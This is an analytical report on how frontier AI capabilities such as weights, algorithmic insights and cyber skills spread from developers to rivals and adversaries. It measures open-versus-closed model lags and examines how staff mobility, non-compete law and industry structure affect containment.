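# How AI capabilities leak between companies and to adversaries, and how the number and size of companies affects containment

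## What can leak from an AI company, and what containing it means

A company that develops a new artificial-intelligence (AI) capability seldom remains the only one to have it. Engineers take their knowledge to new jobs, and researchers publish their work. Customers can learn from the model's answers, and business partners receive copies under licence. Thieves, some of them working for governments, try to steal what they cannot buy. All of this is leakage in the broad sense, meaning the spread of a capability from its first developer to anyone else, whether or not the developer intended it. Leakage matters most when the capability could do serious harm, as with a model that can find ways to break into computer networks.

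The companies in question are mainly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the best current performance. It is not obvious whether a dangerous capability is safer with one big developer or with many small ones, because a big company has more people who might reveal it, while many small companies have more security departments that might fail, perhaps with the same secret in each.

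### Weights, insights, tacit knowledge and outputs

A modern AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model does its task well. The finished weights fit in a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model, and the developer cannot take the file back. Some developers deliberately let anyone download their model's weights, and such a model is called open-weight.

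An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts insights by the stage at which they help. Some, such as a better network design or a better way to clean data, improve training. Others improve a model after its main training, often at low cost, and others make the finished model faster or cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and common knowledge in the field.

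Some of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but haven't written down, so a thief can't get it by copying the company's documents. An example is a sense of which warning signs in a month-long training run call for a restart and which will pass.

A company sells its models' outputs (the answers they give), unlike the other things that can leak. Outputs can still leak a capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They can also come from models that aren't on sale. In July 2025 a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models of the developer xAI, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models. Someone with such access can collect a model's answers without holding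 its weights.

Weights and insights differ most in what a thief can do with them. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen insight is not a working model, but it can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole this method before its developers published it would have had a way to make each later model much better. To profit from it, the thief would have needed chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who had them.

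According to the same study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By this rough measure, a developer cut off from a year's worth of insights would need almost three times as many chips to keep up. The advantage from any single company's secrets is smaller, since much of the progress in those years came from published work.

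Insight theft has already happened. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design their models, according to AI Frontiers.

### What makes an insight hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is complexity and size, since a short idea is easier to take than a big system. The second is access, or how many people need the insight to do their work. The third is medium, or where the insight is stored, whether in code, documents, model weights or someone's memory. The fourth is observability, or how much an outsider can work out from the product, for example from its answers or speed.

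How much the insight is worth to whoever gets it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it keeps its value, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon someone else finds it. Independent discovery is when a second developer finds the same capability without any leak from the first.

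Two examples show how much insights can differ. Gradient clipping is a short training trick that has long been public. If the correction computed at one training step exceeds a set limit, the trick shrinks it to that limit, so that a single bad step cannot ruin the run. The other example is a company's whole training pipeline, the tens of thousands of lines of code that prepare the data, spread the work over many chips and recover from failures. The entries below treat gradient clipping as if it were still secret, and they are judgements rather than measurements.

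| Property | Gradient clipping, if it were secret | A large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | One sentence; anyone who hears it can remember it | Far too big to memorise; a thief must copy files or hire several people |
| Access | Everyone who runs or repairs training | Many engineers work on parts, few understand all of it |
| Medium | Heads, chat messages, a few lines of code | Code, settings, documents and much tacit knowledge |
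| Observability | Almost none from outside | Some design choices show in speed and outputs, most do not |
| Transferability | High; it suits many kinds of neural network | Low to middling; it fits one company's chips and data |
| Shelf life | Useful for many years, but other teams would soon find it | Parts date quickly, yet a rival needs long to rebuild the whole |

One departing engineer or one careless chat over dinner is enough to leak a trick like this in full, so the risk depends almost entirely on how many people know it. A pipeline leaks in pieces, and a piece may be of little use without the rest or without someone who has run the pipeline.

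Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose core idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their view rests on the judgement of participants in a workshop of twenty experts rather than a count of insights, but the example is convincing. They also point out that one insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code doesn't stop those people from sharing the recipe.

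This is why they stress compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person or team knows only the part they need. It shrinks the attack surface, which is all the people, systems and places through which someone could take a secret.

### Who receives it, and how late

Whether a leak does damage depends on who receives it. A domestic rival already has chips, data and experienced staff, so a leaked insight may help it as early as its next training run. Stolen weights are less useful to it because it could hardly sell access to them without facing legal action.

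The reverse is nearly true for the public, which includes criminals. Few private individuals can pay for a large training run, so most insights about training are useless to them, but a file of weights is very valuable. Cheap methods for improving a model after training are an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out because a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download.

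A hostile state can use both. It has money and engineers. It may lack chips, because the United States restricts their export, but insights help make up for that. It can also put far more effort into theft than a company can. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (a lone amateur) to OC5 (a leading state's top-priority operation), with matching insight security levels from ISL1 to ISL5.

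Better algorithms can reduce the hardware needed to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute, partly because of algorithmic innovations. The saving was smaller than headlines suggested, because the widely reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

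A secret that leaks to one of these recipients can reach the others. Whatever reaches the public also reaches rivals and states. A rival that learns a secret becomes another holder, meaning an organisation that has the secret and so can leak it.

Containment rarely means that nobody else ever gets the capability. Other developers work on the same problems, and sooner or later one of them succeeds without help. What a company or government can usually buy is delay. Containment time is the time between one developer gaining a capability and a specified outsider having it. For a single possible leak it can be written as

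T = min(D, L + U)

Here D is the time the outsider would need to discover the capability independently, L is the time until the leak reaches the outsider, and U is the time the outsider then needs to put the material to use. D and L are both measured from the day the first developer has the capability. If several leaks are possible, only the one with the smallest L + U matters.

Suppose a rival is twelve months from finding a capability by itself. If an insight leaks after four months and takes six months to apply, containment time is ten months, two months less than without the leak. If weights leak at four months instead and take half a month to set up, containment time is four and a half months. If the insight leaks only after eight months, applying it would take the rival until month fourteen, so containment time stays at twelve months. A partial leak can also shorten D, which the formula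 ignores. Half a pipeline may never be enough to produce the capability, but it can still spare the rival some dead ends.

A company's lead over attackers starts when it begins using a model internally, before the product launch. An AI Frontiers commentary notes that models spend months in internal use and testing before release, and suggests that security firms could use the newest models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. How much a six-month delay helps depends on whether the repairs take three months or two years.

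### Four features of an industry's structure

How fast secrets leak depends partly on how an industry is divided into firms. The four main features of this division are the number of firms, their size, the overlap of their secrets (how far different firms hold the same ones), and their links to suppliers and hosts (companies whose data centres run another company's models).

Overlap in what companies know may matter more than head count. Suppose 200 people at one large company know a technique, and the company splits into ten. If only one successor keeps using the technique, perhaps 20 people still use it, but the other 180 still know it. If all ten keep using it, the number stays at 200, but ten security teams must all protect it instead of one. If each successor then hires a full team, more people will know the technique than before the split.

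Smaller companies can mean fewer leaks or more. A large company exposes a secret to more people if it shares freely inside, but it can afford to compartmentalize information and hire guards when a company of fifty people cannot. The useful measure is the leak rate, which is the expected number of leaks of a secret per year from a given source, summed over all the secret's holders.

A list of AI developers leaves out the other companies that hold their sensitive material. A cloud company may store the weights, and a contractor may see part of the training data. If ten developers rent from the same cloud company, one break-in there could in principle expose all ten.

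### The industry in late 2026

Five American developers stand out for their computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates their compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX.

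| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented |
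| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

Each of the five had less than 30 per cent of their combined total. The figures are a year old, and the order may have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's at three times.

The count of five firms is also low. Epoch AI started with the largest American developers in *AI Chip Users* (2026) because its researchers know them best. It acknowledges that a company with less money can still be at the frontier if its models are competitive, and gives the leading Chinese labs as an example. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. From an American point of view, these firms could receive leaked secrets, but they also have secrets of their own.

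The newer small labs include Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and Thinking Machines Lab, started in 2025 by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. Each began with a few dozen people at most. Private companies like these don't have to publish their headcount or compute, so estimates for this group are much rougher.

The big developers now employ thousands of people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the company's registration filing. More than four in five of its employees had joined in the previous 21 months. The best figure for OpenAI is older and less certain. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double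 its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from March that the company had 4,500 staff and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, which Reuters could not confirm at the time.

A company's headcount is a poor measure of how many people and programs have access to its secrets. It includes many employees who sell, recruit or keep the accounts and never see a training secret. Headcounts are also hard to compare, and Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that the figure for a division such as Google DeepMind may leave out support staff whom OpenAI counts. No headcount includes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, though an agent that reads internal code and chat is another place where secrets are held. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours at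 the company for every hour worked by an employee.

Outsiders can't measure overlap directly, but there are signs that it is high. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's hires in the first half of 2026 included co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI, and the president of Microsoft's AI platform. The founders of the two small labs above had both helped to run OpenAI. These people knew company secrets, but their moves don't prove that any particular secret moved with them.

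The industry looks most concentrated in its links to hosts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Some hosts compete with their tenants. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns Google DeepMind, while SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. These ties will not loosen soon, because Anthropic has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of compute, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A new small lab that rents its chips will probably rent them from the same few hosts, so the number of developers could double without any increase in the number of hosts.

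To judge whether an AI industry would contain a given capability, an analyst first has to specify the capability, who might obtain it, and how long the lead would last without any leaks. The analyst then estimates how much would leak through each channel and adds up the estimates for the industry's structure, whether it has one firm, a few or many. Because the inputs are rough, the total needs to be checked against past attempts by governments and companies to keep technologies secret. Choosing protective measures comes last because it depends on which channel leaks most. For example, exit interviews don't prevent break-ins at a cloud host.

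## How long a lead over rivals lasts today

Outsiders can't time individual leaks, because companies don't announce when a rival obtains their secrets, but they can compare release dates and test scores. If a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) reaches some score in January and an open-weight model reaches it in June, the lead lasted five months. Any leaks in between have already shortened that lead, so it gives an estimate of how long leads last with today's staff turnover, publishing habits and security.

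### Turning test scores into months

A single test is a poor way to measure a lead, because strong models all score near full marks on an easy test and weak models all score near zero on a hard one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues also warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of tests, since each test suits the models of its own period.

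The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, or benchmarks, on one scale. Each AI model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty d and a slope s. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that d is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, while s measures how sharply scores respond to capability. In the usual form of such a model, the predicted score is

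score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent on it, and a model with a capability of 158 about 69 per cent. Epoch AI picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores, so not every model has to be tested on every benchmark.

To convert the gap in scores from points to months, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag averaged four months and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

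From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and by 7 points. The later figure of four months is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening, especially as the method had changed slightly. The lag also varied widely. In 2024 it disappeared for a while, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

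Leads among the big American developers are far shorter. In Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later. Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026 and held it for two weeks. The gaps between these scores are smaller than the error in them, so it is fairer to call the companies level.

### Why 8 points come to four months

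The best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points should take nearly seven months, but the direct measurement is four months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Because the scores contain error, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on randomly redrawn sets of benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, even if its best estimate is still lower. When Epoch AI required a higher best estimate, the lag grew to six months.

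Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The best closed model on 28 May, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, that 7.8-point gap equals between six and seven months of progress. Comparing dates gives a lag of 6.3 months. The record stood at 150.0 from August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November, so by its best estimate Kimi K2.6 matched the frontier as it was on 17 November, 6.3 months before 28 May. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) under the 5 per cent rule, but not with GPT-5.3 Codex, which set a record of 155.9 on 5 February 2026, the matching date moves to 4 February and the lag falls to 3.7 months.

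The small remaining difference arises because records rise in jumps. The rule counts from the last day an old record stood, so every pause between releases makes the follower's measured lag shorter.

Outsiders could plausibly have matched the frontier after roughly four months at the earliest, but six months is the better guess. Anyone planning for the bad case should assume four.

### Later results, and why they disagree

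Several groups have measured the gap since. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in its own evaluations. scaling01 placed Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on both the ECI and an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap by the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier closed models' scores.

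| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| scaling01, preliminary ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Mozilla, task length | Fitted trend, September 2026 | About 4.4 |
| Raschka, earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3.1 (93 days) |
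| Raschka, earlier frontier scores | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 5.8 (177 days) |

Most of the strongest open-weight models since mid-2024 have been Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models has been nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. Amazon's Ergo is an American exception, but it trails the best closed models by more than the Chinese model Kimi does.

The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 looks only six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 58 per cent of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which open developers train heavily for. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored below a closed model released seven months earlier.

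How large a lead looks also depends on the unit. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Mozilla found a difference of five ECI points in September, which is also about 3 per cent of a score near 160. But if scores rise by 14 points a year, five points is more than four months of progress.

The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, published a week later, does not yet show a wider gap.

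### Public tests and private tests

Across 17 benchmarks, open models are roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The gap is the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold on a benchmark, say 40 per cent, to when an open model passes it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 passed on 20 January 2025, and each of these counts as a gap of 4.3 months. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the time of R1 and has grown since.

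The most likely explanation is that models get practice on public benchmarks. Anyone can download the questions, some end up in training data, and developers can tune a model until it does well on that kind of question. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the closed American ones because they want to seem close behind, but still considers their models strong. Epoch AI lists weaker results on private tests as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low. CAISI's evaluations have used private tests as well as public ones, which may explain part of its higher figure.

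Private tests can also exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. Developers of closed models have also had some exposure to two of the private benchmarks, which would make their models look better.

The private figure seems more relevant for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker wants a model to break into a network it has never seen, and a test with unseen questions is closer to that than one whose questions have been online for a year. But some harmful tasks are routine, and the public figure may be more accurate for those. A working range of four to ten months covers both.

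All of these lags measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. Containment time is how long outsiders will need to match today's best closed model. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. scaling01 estimates that closed models have been extending their lead, and that the leading Chinese developers would need about 8.6 to 8.8 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. On the same index, Kimi K3's backward lag was about five months.

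### One cyber capability, from first developer to open weights

General scores can hide how far behind a model is in the capability that matters. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag for hacking skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI.

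Researchers can track a single capability with "The Last Ones," one of the institute's simulations. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and breaking all the way in takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff have access to Mythos Preview | 0 |
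| 7 April | Anthropic launches Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3 | 142 |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3's weights | 153 |

The first date is somewhat uncertain because the version staff used in February may have differed from the one Anthropic launched. The last date comes from *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026). The table includes GPT-5.5 because UK AISI counted it, along with Mythos Preview, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. That makes OpenAI the second developer to reach roughly this level.

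Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The capability reached the public 111 days (3.6 months) after the launch of Mythos Preview and five months after the first internal use.

Whether that counts as having the capability depends on the standard used. The best closed models completed the network in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the closed models reached step 28.5. The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The leading models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, so by that standard the capability was still contained in July.

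A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because ten independent attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real attacker might not get ten attempts.

### What a measured lag leaves out

We can't tell from a four-month lag how the follower caught up. In the formula for containment time, T = min(D, L + U), T is four months if the follower needed four months alone (D = 4) and nothing leaked. T is also four months if the follower would have needed a year alone (D = 12), but a secret leaked after two months (L = 2) and took two more to apply (U = 2). Better security would add eight months to the lead in the second case and nothing in the first.

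How long followers take to catch up depends on several things at once. Published research helps all of them, and distillation probably accounts for some of the catching up. Lambert describes another route that requires no leak, in which the leading American labs pay very high prices for new training tasks and data, and the followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

Epoch AI's measurements also leave out unreleased models, because it can score only models with enough public results and developers sometimes hold back their strongest ones. Mythos Preview launched six weeks after staff began using it. Adding those weeks would lengthen a measured lead of four months to about five and a half if rivals released their models as soon as they had them. Rivals also delay releases, so the true correction is smaller, and the lead over a state that develops AI in secret could even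 be shorter than measured.

### Discovery without a leak

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. That is too little time to train a large model, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 by studying Mythos Preview after its launch. An earlier leak of some technique is possible, but parallel work is a simpler explanation. The two companies have similar chips and similarly trained staff, and they work on the same problems.

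In a clearer and more recent case, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

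These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". Rivals have to obtain or reinvent a training technique that begins in one company, but any developer with a strong enough model can find a flaw in a public algorithm by asking the model to look for it. This is true even if every employee of the first company keeps quiet and no thief gets in. In that case, L in the formula is infinite and containment time equals D.

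It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. They could also have made their discoveries "separately" and still have had some information in common. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks, found with a model's help, on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Every other developer could learn from this paper that such a search was worth the computing time.

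Warnings have the same side effect. US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). A rival that had been unsure whether there was anything to find now knows there is, which shortens D. The warning was probably still justified, because without it the owners of vulnerable systems would have had no reason to hurry.

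More developers can mean earlier independent discovery, but this depends partly on how much computing power each one has. Suppose each rival has a 5 per cent chance per month of finding a given weakness. One rival then has about a 26 per cent chance of finding it within six months. With five such rivals, the chance that at least one finds it is about 79 per cent. If the five are instead fragments of one company, each with a fifth of the computing power and a 1 per cent chance per month, the combined chance is again about 26 per cent. It may be lower if only a very large model can find the weakness, or higher if the five teams try different approaches. These figures assume that the rivals' chances are independent, which is not quite true because a general advance in AI helps all of them at once.

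Each additional developer that discovers a capability also becomes another holder of it. Having a single large developer prevents this only while there are no capable rivals abroad. The joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones, and cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Keeping a weakness of this kind secret is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The date of their discoveries is secret, but suppose it was October 2026. If an open-weight model follows after the usual four to ten months, plus six weeks for the lead held by unreleased models, it could find the same weaknesses between March and September 2027. The two companies might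 finish in time, but organisations that keep to the old timetable of several years would not.

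## Leaks through staff who change employers

The measured leads of four to ten months already reflect whatever departing employees took to their next jobs. Locks and passwords do little to stop these leaks, because a good researcher carries much of what they know in their head, and the law lets them keep most of it.

### What a researcher can take along

A researcher who spends two years training models at one frontier developer and then joins another brings general skills, such as finding the cause of a failing run. They also remember which ideas failed and have seen certain methods work at full scale, which gives the new employer the confidence to spend money on those methods. They are not allowed to bring the old employer's files or code.

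An employee who moves to a rival can save it months of work from memory alone. Suppose the rival has six possible fixes for an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order takes three and a half months on average. If the new employee remembers that three of the six failed, the average falls to two months, and if they remember which fix works, testing takes only one.

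American law lets employees keep using their general skills and industry knowledge, but forbids them to use or disclose a former employer's trade secrets. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) explains how the law distinguishes the two. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most states have adopted in some form, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A new employer that uses the secret is liable if it knew or had reason to know that the secret reached it improperly.

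A folder of code fits this definition, but a feel for which training runs to restart is hard to distinguish from ordinary professional skill. A list of failed experiments can also be a trade secret, though the former employer would have to prove that a rival skipped an experiment because of it. Unfinished ideas are also hard for an employer to claim. According to Gilson, an invention belongs to the employee until it is complete and there is written evidence of it, so an engineer with a promising idea can resign before writing it down.

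Even a strong claim is expensive to pursue, because the legal questions are vague enough that judges seldom settle them without a trial. The company also has to describe its secret to the court, which exposes the secret to more people. Gilson quotes the legal scholar Robert Merges, who found such suits "rarely successful where the former employee(s) take nothing tangible with them". Gilson also notes that delay favors the defendant. This matters in AI because a lead of a few months will be over long before a trial.

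A non-compete clause avoids the problem of proof. The employee promises not to join or start a competitor for a set period after leaving, typically one to two years. Gilson argues that by then, most of what they know about the old employer's technology has lost its value. AI leads are so short that a one-year clause would outlast most of them. But it wouldn't stop the person from talking to friends at other companies.

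California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since the 1870s, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Massachusetts did enforce them when Gilson wrote, and its courts granted eight of the ten preliminary injunctions that employers sought under them between February 1994 and July 1996. AI companies elsewhere do use non-competes, and Fortune (2025) reported that rivals were trying to keep elite researchers by combining very high pay with strict non-competes.

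### Evidence from engineers and inventors

Patents make some of this movement visible because each one names its inventors and cites earlier work. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) traced citations to important semiconductor patents and followed the patent holders from firm to firm. They found that engineers who changed jobs within a region helped spread knowledge there. But patents are public, so these citations track the know-how around an invention rather than secrets.

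Gilson used the same idea to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Gilson thought California's ban on non-competes came first and led to the relaxed business culture that other scholars had credited, since employers who couldn't stop people from leaving had to get used to it. The two regions differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle whether this explanation is right.

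*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) covers many more places, using a US government survey from 1994 to 2001 in which interviewers asked people each month whether they still had the same employer. Among 2,972 male graduates in the computer industry, 1.95 per cent changed employer in an average month, or about 21 per cent a year. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by 0.8 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the average. Living in any of California's computer clusters raised it by 1.1 points, or 56 per cent. In other industries, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere.

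These results fit Gilson's theory, but the details weaken the case for it. Moves between computer firms matter most for leaks. Silicon Valley's rate of such moves was nearly 90 per cent above average, but Los Angeles and San Diego, which have the same law, showed no clear effect. The estimate for Massachusetts was too imprecise to distinguish from California's. Fallick and colleagues also had no employment contracts to examine, and they accept that local culture may be part of the explanation.

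Michigan is a better test because its law seems to have changed by accident. In 1985 a general antitrust reform repealed the state's 80-year-old ban on non-competes, and local lawyers later recalled no debate about the repeal. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) followed 98,468 inventors who, before the change, had patented in Michigan or in one of ten states that still refused to enforce non-competes. It counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer.

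After the repeal, the rate at which Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers fell by 19.8 per cent relative to the rate in the other ten states. The figure comes from the January 2008 draft of a paper published in 2009. The data can miss job changes made between two patents, but that should affect all the states alike.

The effect was larger for specialists. An inventor whose work was one standard deviation more concentrated in a single technical field was a further 12.4 per cent less likely to move. A programmer can go to work for a bank, but nearly every other employer that wants someone who can manage a month-long training run is a competitor. Where courts enforce them, non-competes would therefore probably reduce job moves among AI researchers by more than a fifth.

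### Moves between AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many people hired by AI companies were still there two years later. Dataconomy gives SignalFire's figures for Meta and three other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Zeki counted how many research and advanced-engineering staff joined each company for every one who left.

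| Company | Still there after two years | Implied leavers per year | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

The third column is calculated by assuming that the same share of staff leaves in each of the two years. In the last column, Google DeepMind's figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and the others are for 2025. Google DeepMind's figure has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

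The last column reflects growth more than loyalty. A company of 100 people that loses five in a year has 21 arrivals per departure if it doubles in size, but only one if it doesn't grow. Anthropic's ratio of 22 therefore fits with its rapid hiring, and every person it hires from a competitor is a departure from that competitor.

None of these figures measures how many leavers joined a competitor. In the survey that Fallick and colleagues used, about 46 per cent of the computer workers who changed employers stayed in the industry. If the share is similar in AI, between 5 and 9 per cent of a leading company's staff leave for a competitor each year. The figure for researchers may be higher, because competitors want them more than they want staff such as accountants.

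At that rate, if 20 people know a technique, the first of them will leave for a competitor after 7 to 12 months on average. If 200 people know it, one will leave for a competitor every three to five weeks. With a lead of four to ten months, a technique known to 200 people is almost certain to reach a competitor before the lead runs out, while one known to 20 has a fair chance of not leaking this way. A reduction in moves as large as Michigan's would lengthen the 7 to 12 months to about 8 to 15.

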